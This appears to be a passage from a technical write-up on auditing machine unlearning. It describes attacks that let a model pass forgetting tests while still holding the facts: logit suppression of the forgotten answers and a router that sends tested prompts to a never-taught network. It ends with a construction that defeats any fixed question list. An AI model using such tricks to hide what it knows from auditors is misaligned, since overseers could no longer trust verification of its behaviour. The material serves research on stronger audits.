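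Yang and Yeung prove that, under their assumptions, reliably choosing a good candidate requires either the retrained model or other measurements that determine how well that model would do on the forgotten facts. If two situations give identical measurements but call for different levels of forgetting, any fixed rule makes the same choice in both and must be wrong in one.

### Models built to pass

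To check whether deliberate suppression could go undetected, Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the taught model's output scores for the tokens in the forgotten answers. This can lower a probability from 99% to about 0.45% without changing any hidden state. The suppressed models passed the familiarity test in 28 of 45 cells. In 12 of those cells, they also passed all the other tests that run the model without retraining it.

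A set-based test should do much better against this attack if it works on the taught model. All the hidden states are the same as before, so the tolerance sets are too. Relearning would also expose the attack quickly. The 12 successes came from a penalty of fixed size, and an attacker who adjusted the penalty to match the retrained model might succeed more often.

Their other attack used a router that sent prompts naming a forgotten subject to the base model, which had never learned the facts, and sent all other prompts to the taught model. The familiarity test rejected the router in 35 cells and accepted it in 10. The test often detected the router because the base model's predictions for forgotten facts had not changed, while the taught model's predictions for facts it had never seen had drifted slightly during training.

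The router illustrates a limit on any test that uses a finite list of questions. Let Q be the list, f_N a never-taught model and f_T a taught one. Someone who knows the list can build

f(x) = f_N(x) if x is in Q, and f_T(x) otherwise.

This model answers every question in Q exactly as the never-taught model does, so no analysis of those answers can reveal that it still knows the facts. Yang and Yeung limit their claim to testers who see only outputs and have no retrained model. They leave open whether testers could detect the remaining knowledge if they had access to the weights, or if they chose questions at random or in response to earlier answers.

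Reading hidden states doesn't remove the difficulty, because if the router runs only the never-taught network for the tested prompts, the states and their tolerance sets are also those of a never-taught model. Kaleem's suppressed models hide facts in one way, by leaving the lower layers unchanged, so success on them would be little evidence that a test can detect a router. A set-based test might detect that the states for forgotten people come from one network and those for everyone else from another. If it didn't, the taught network could go unused throughout the audit, and only someone who inspected the weights or the code would find it.
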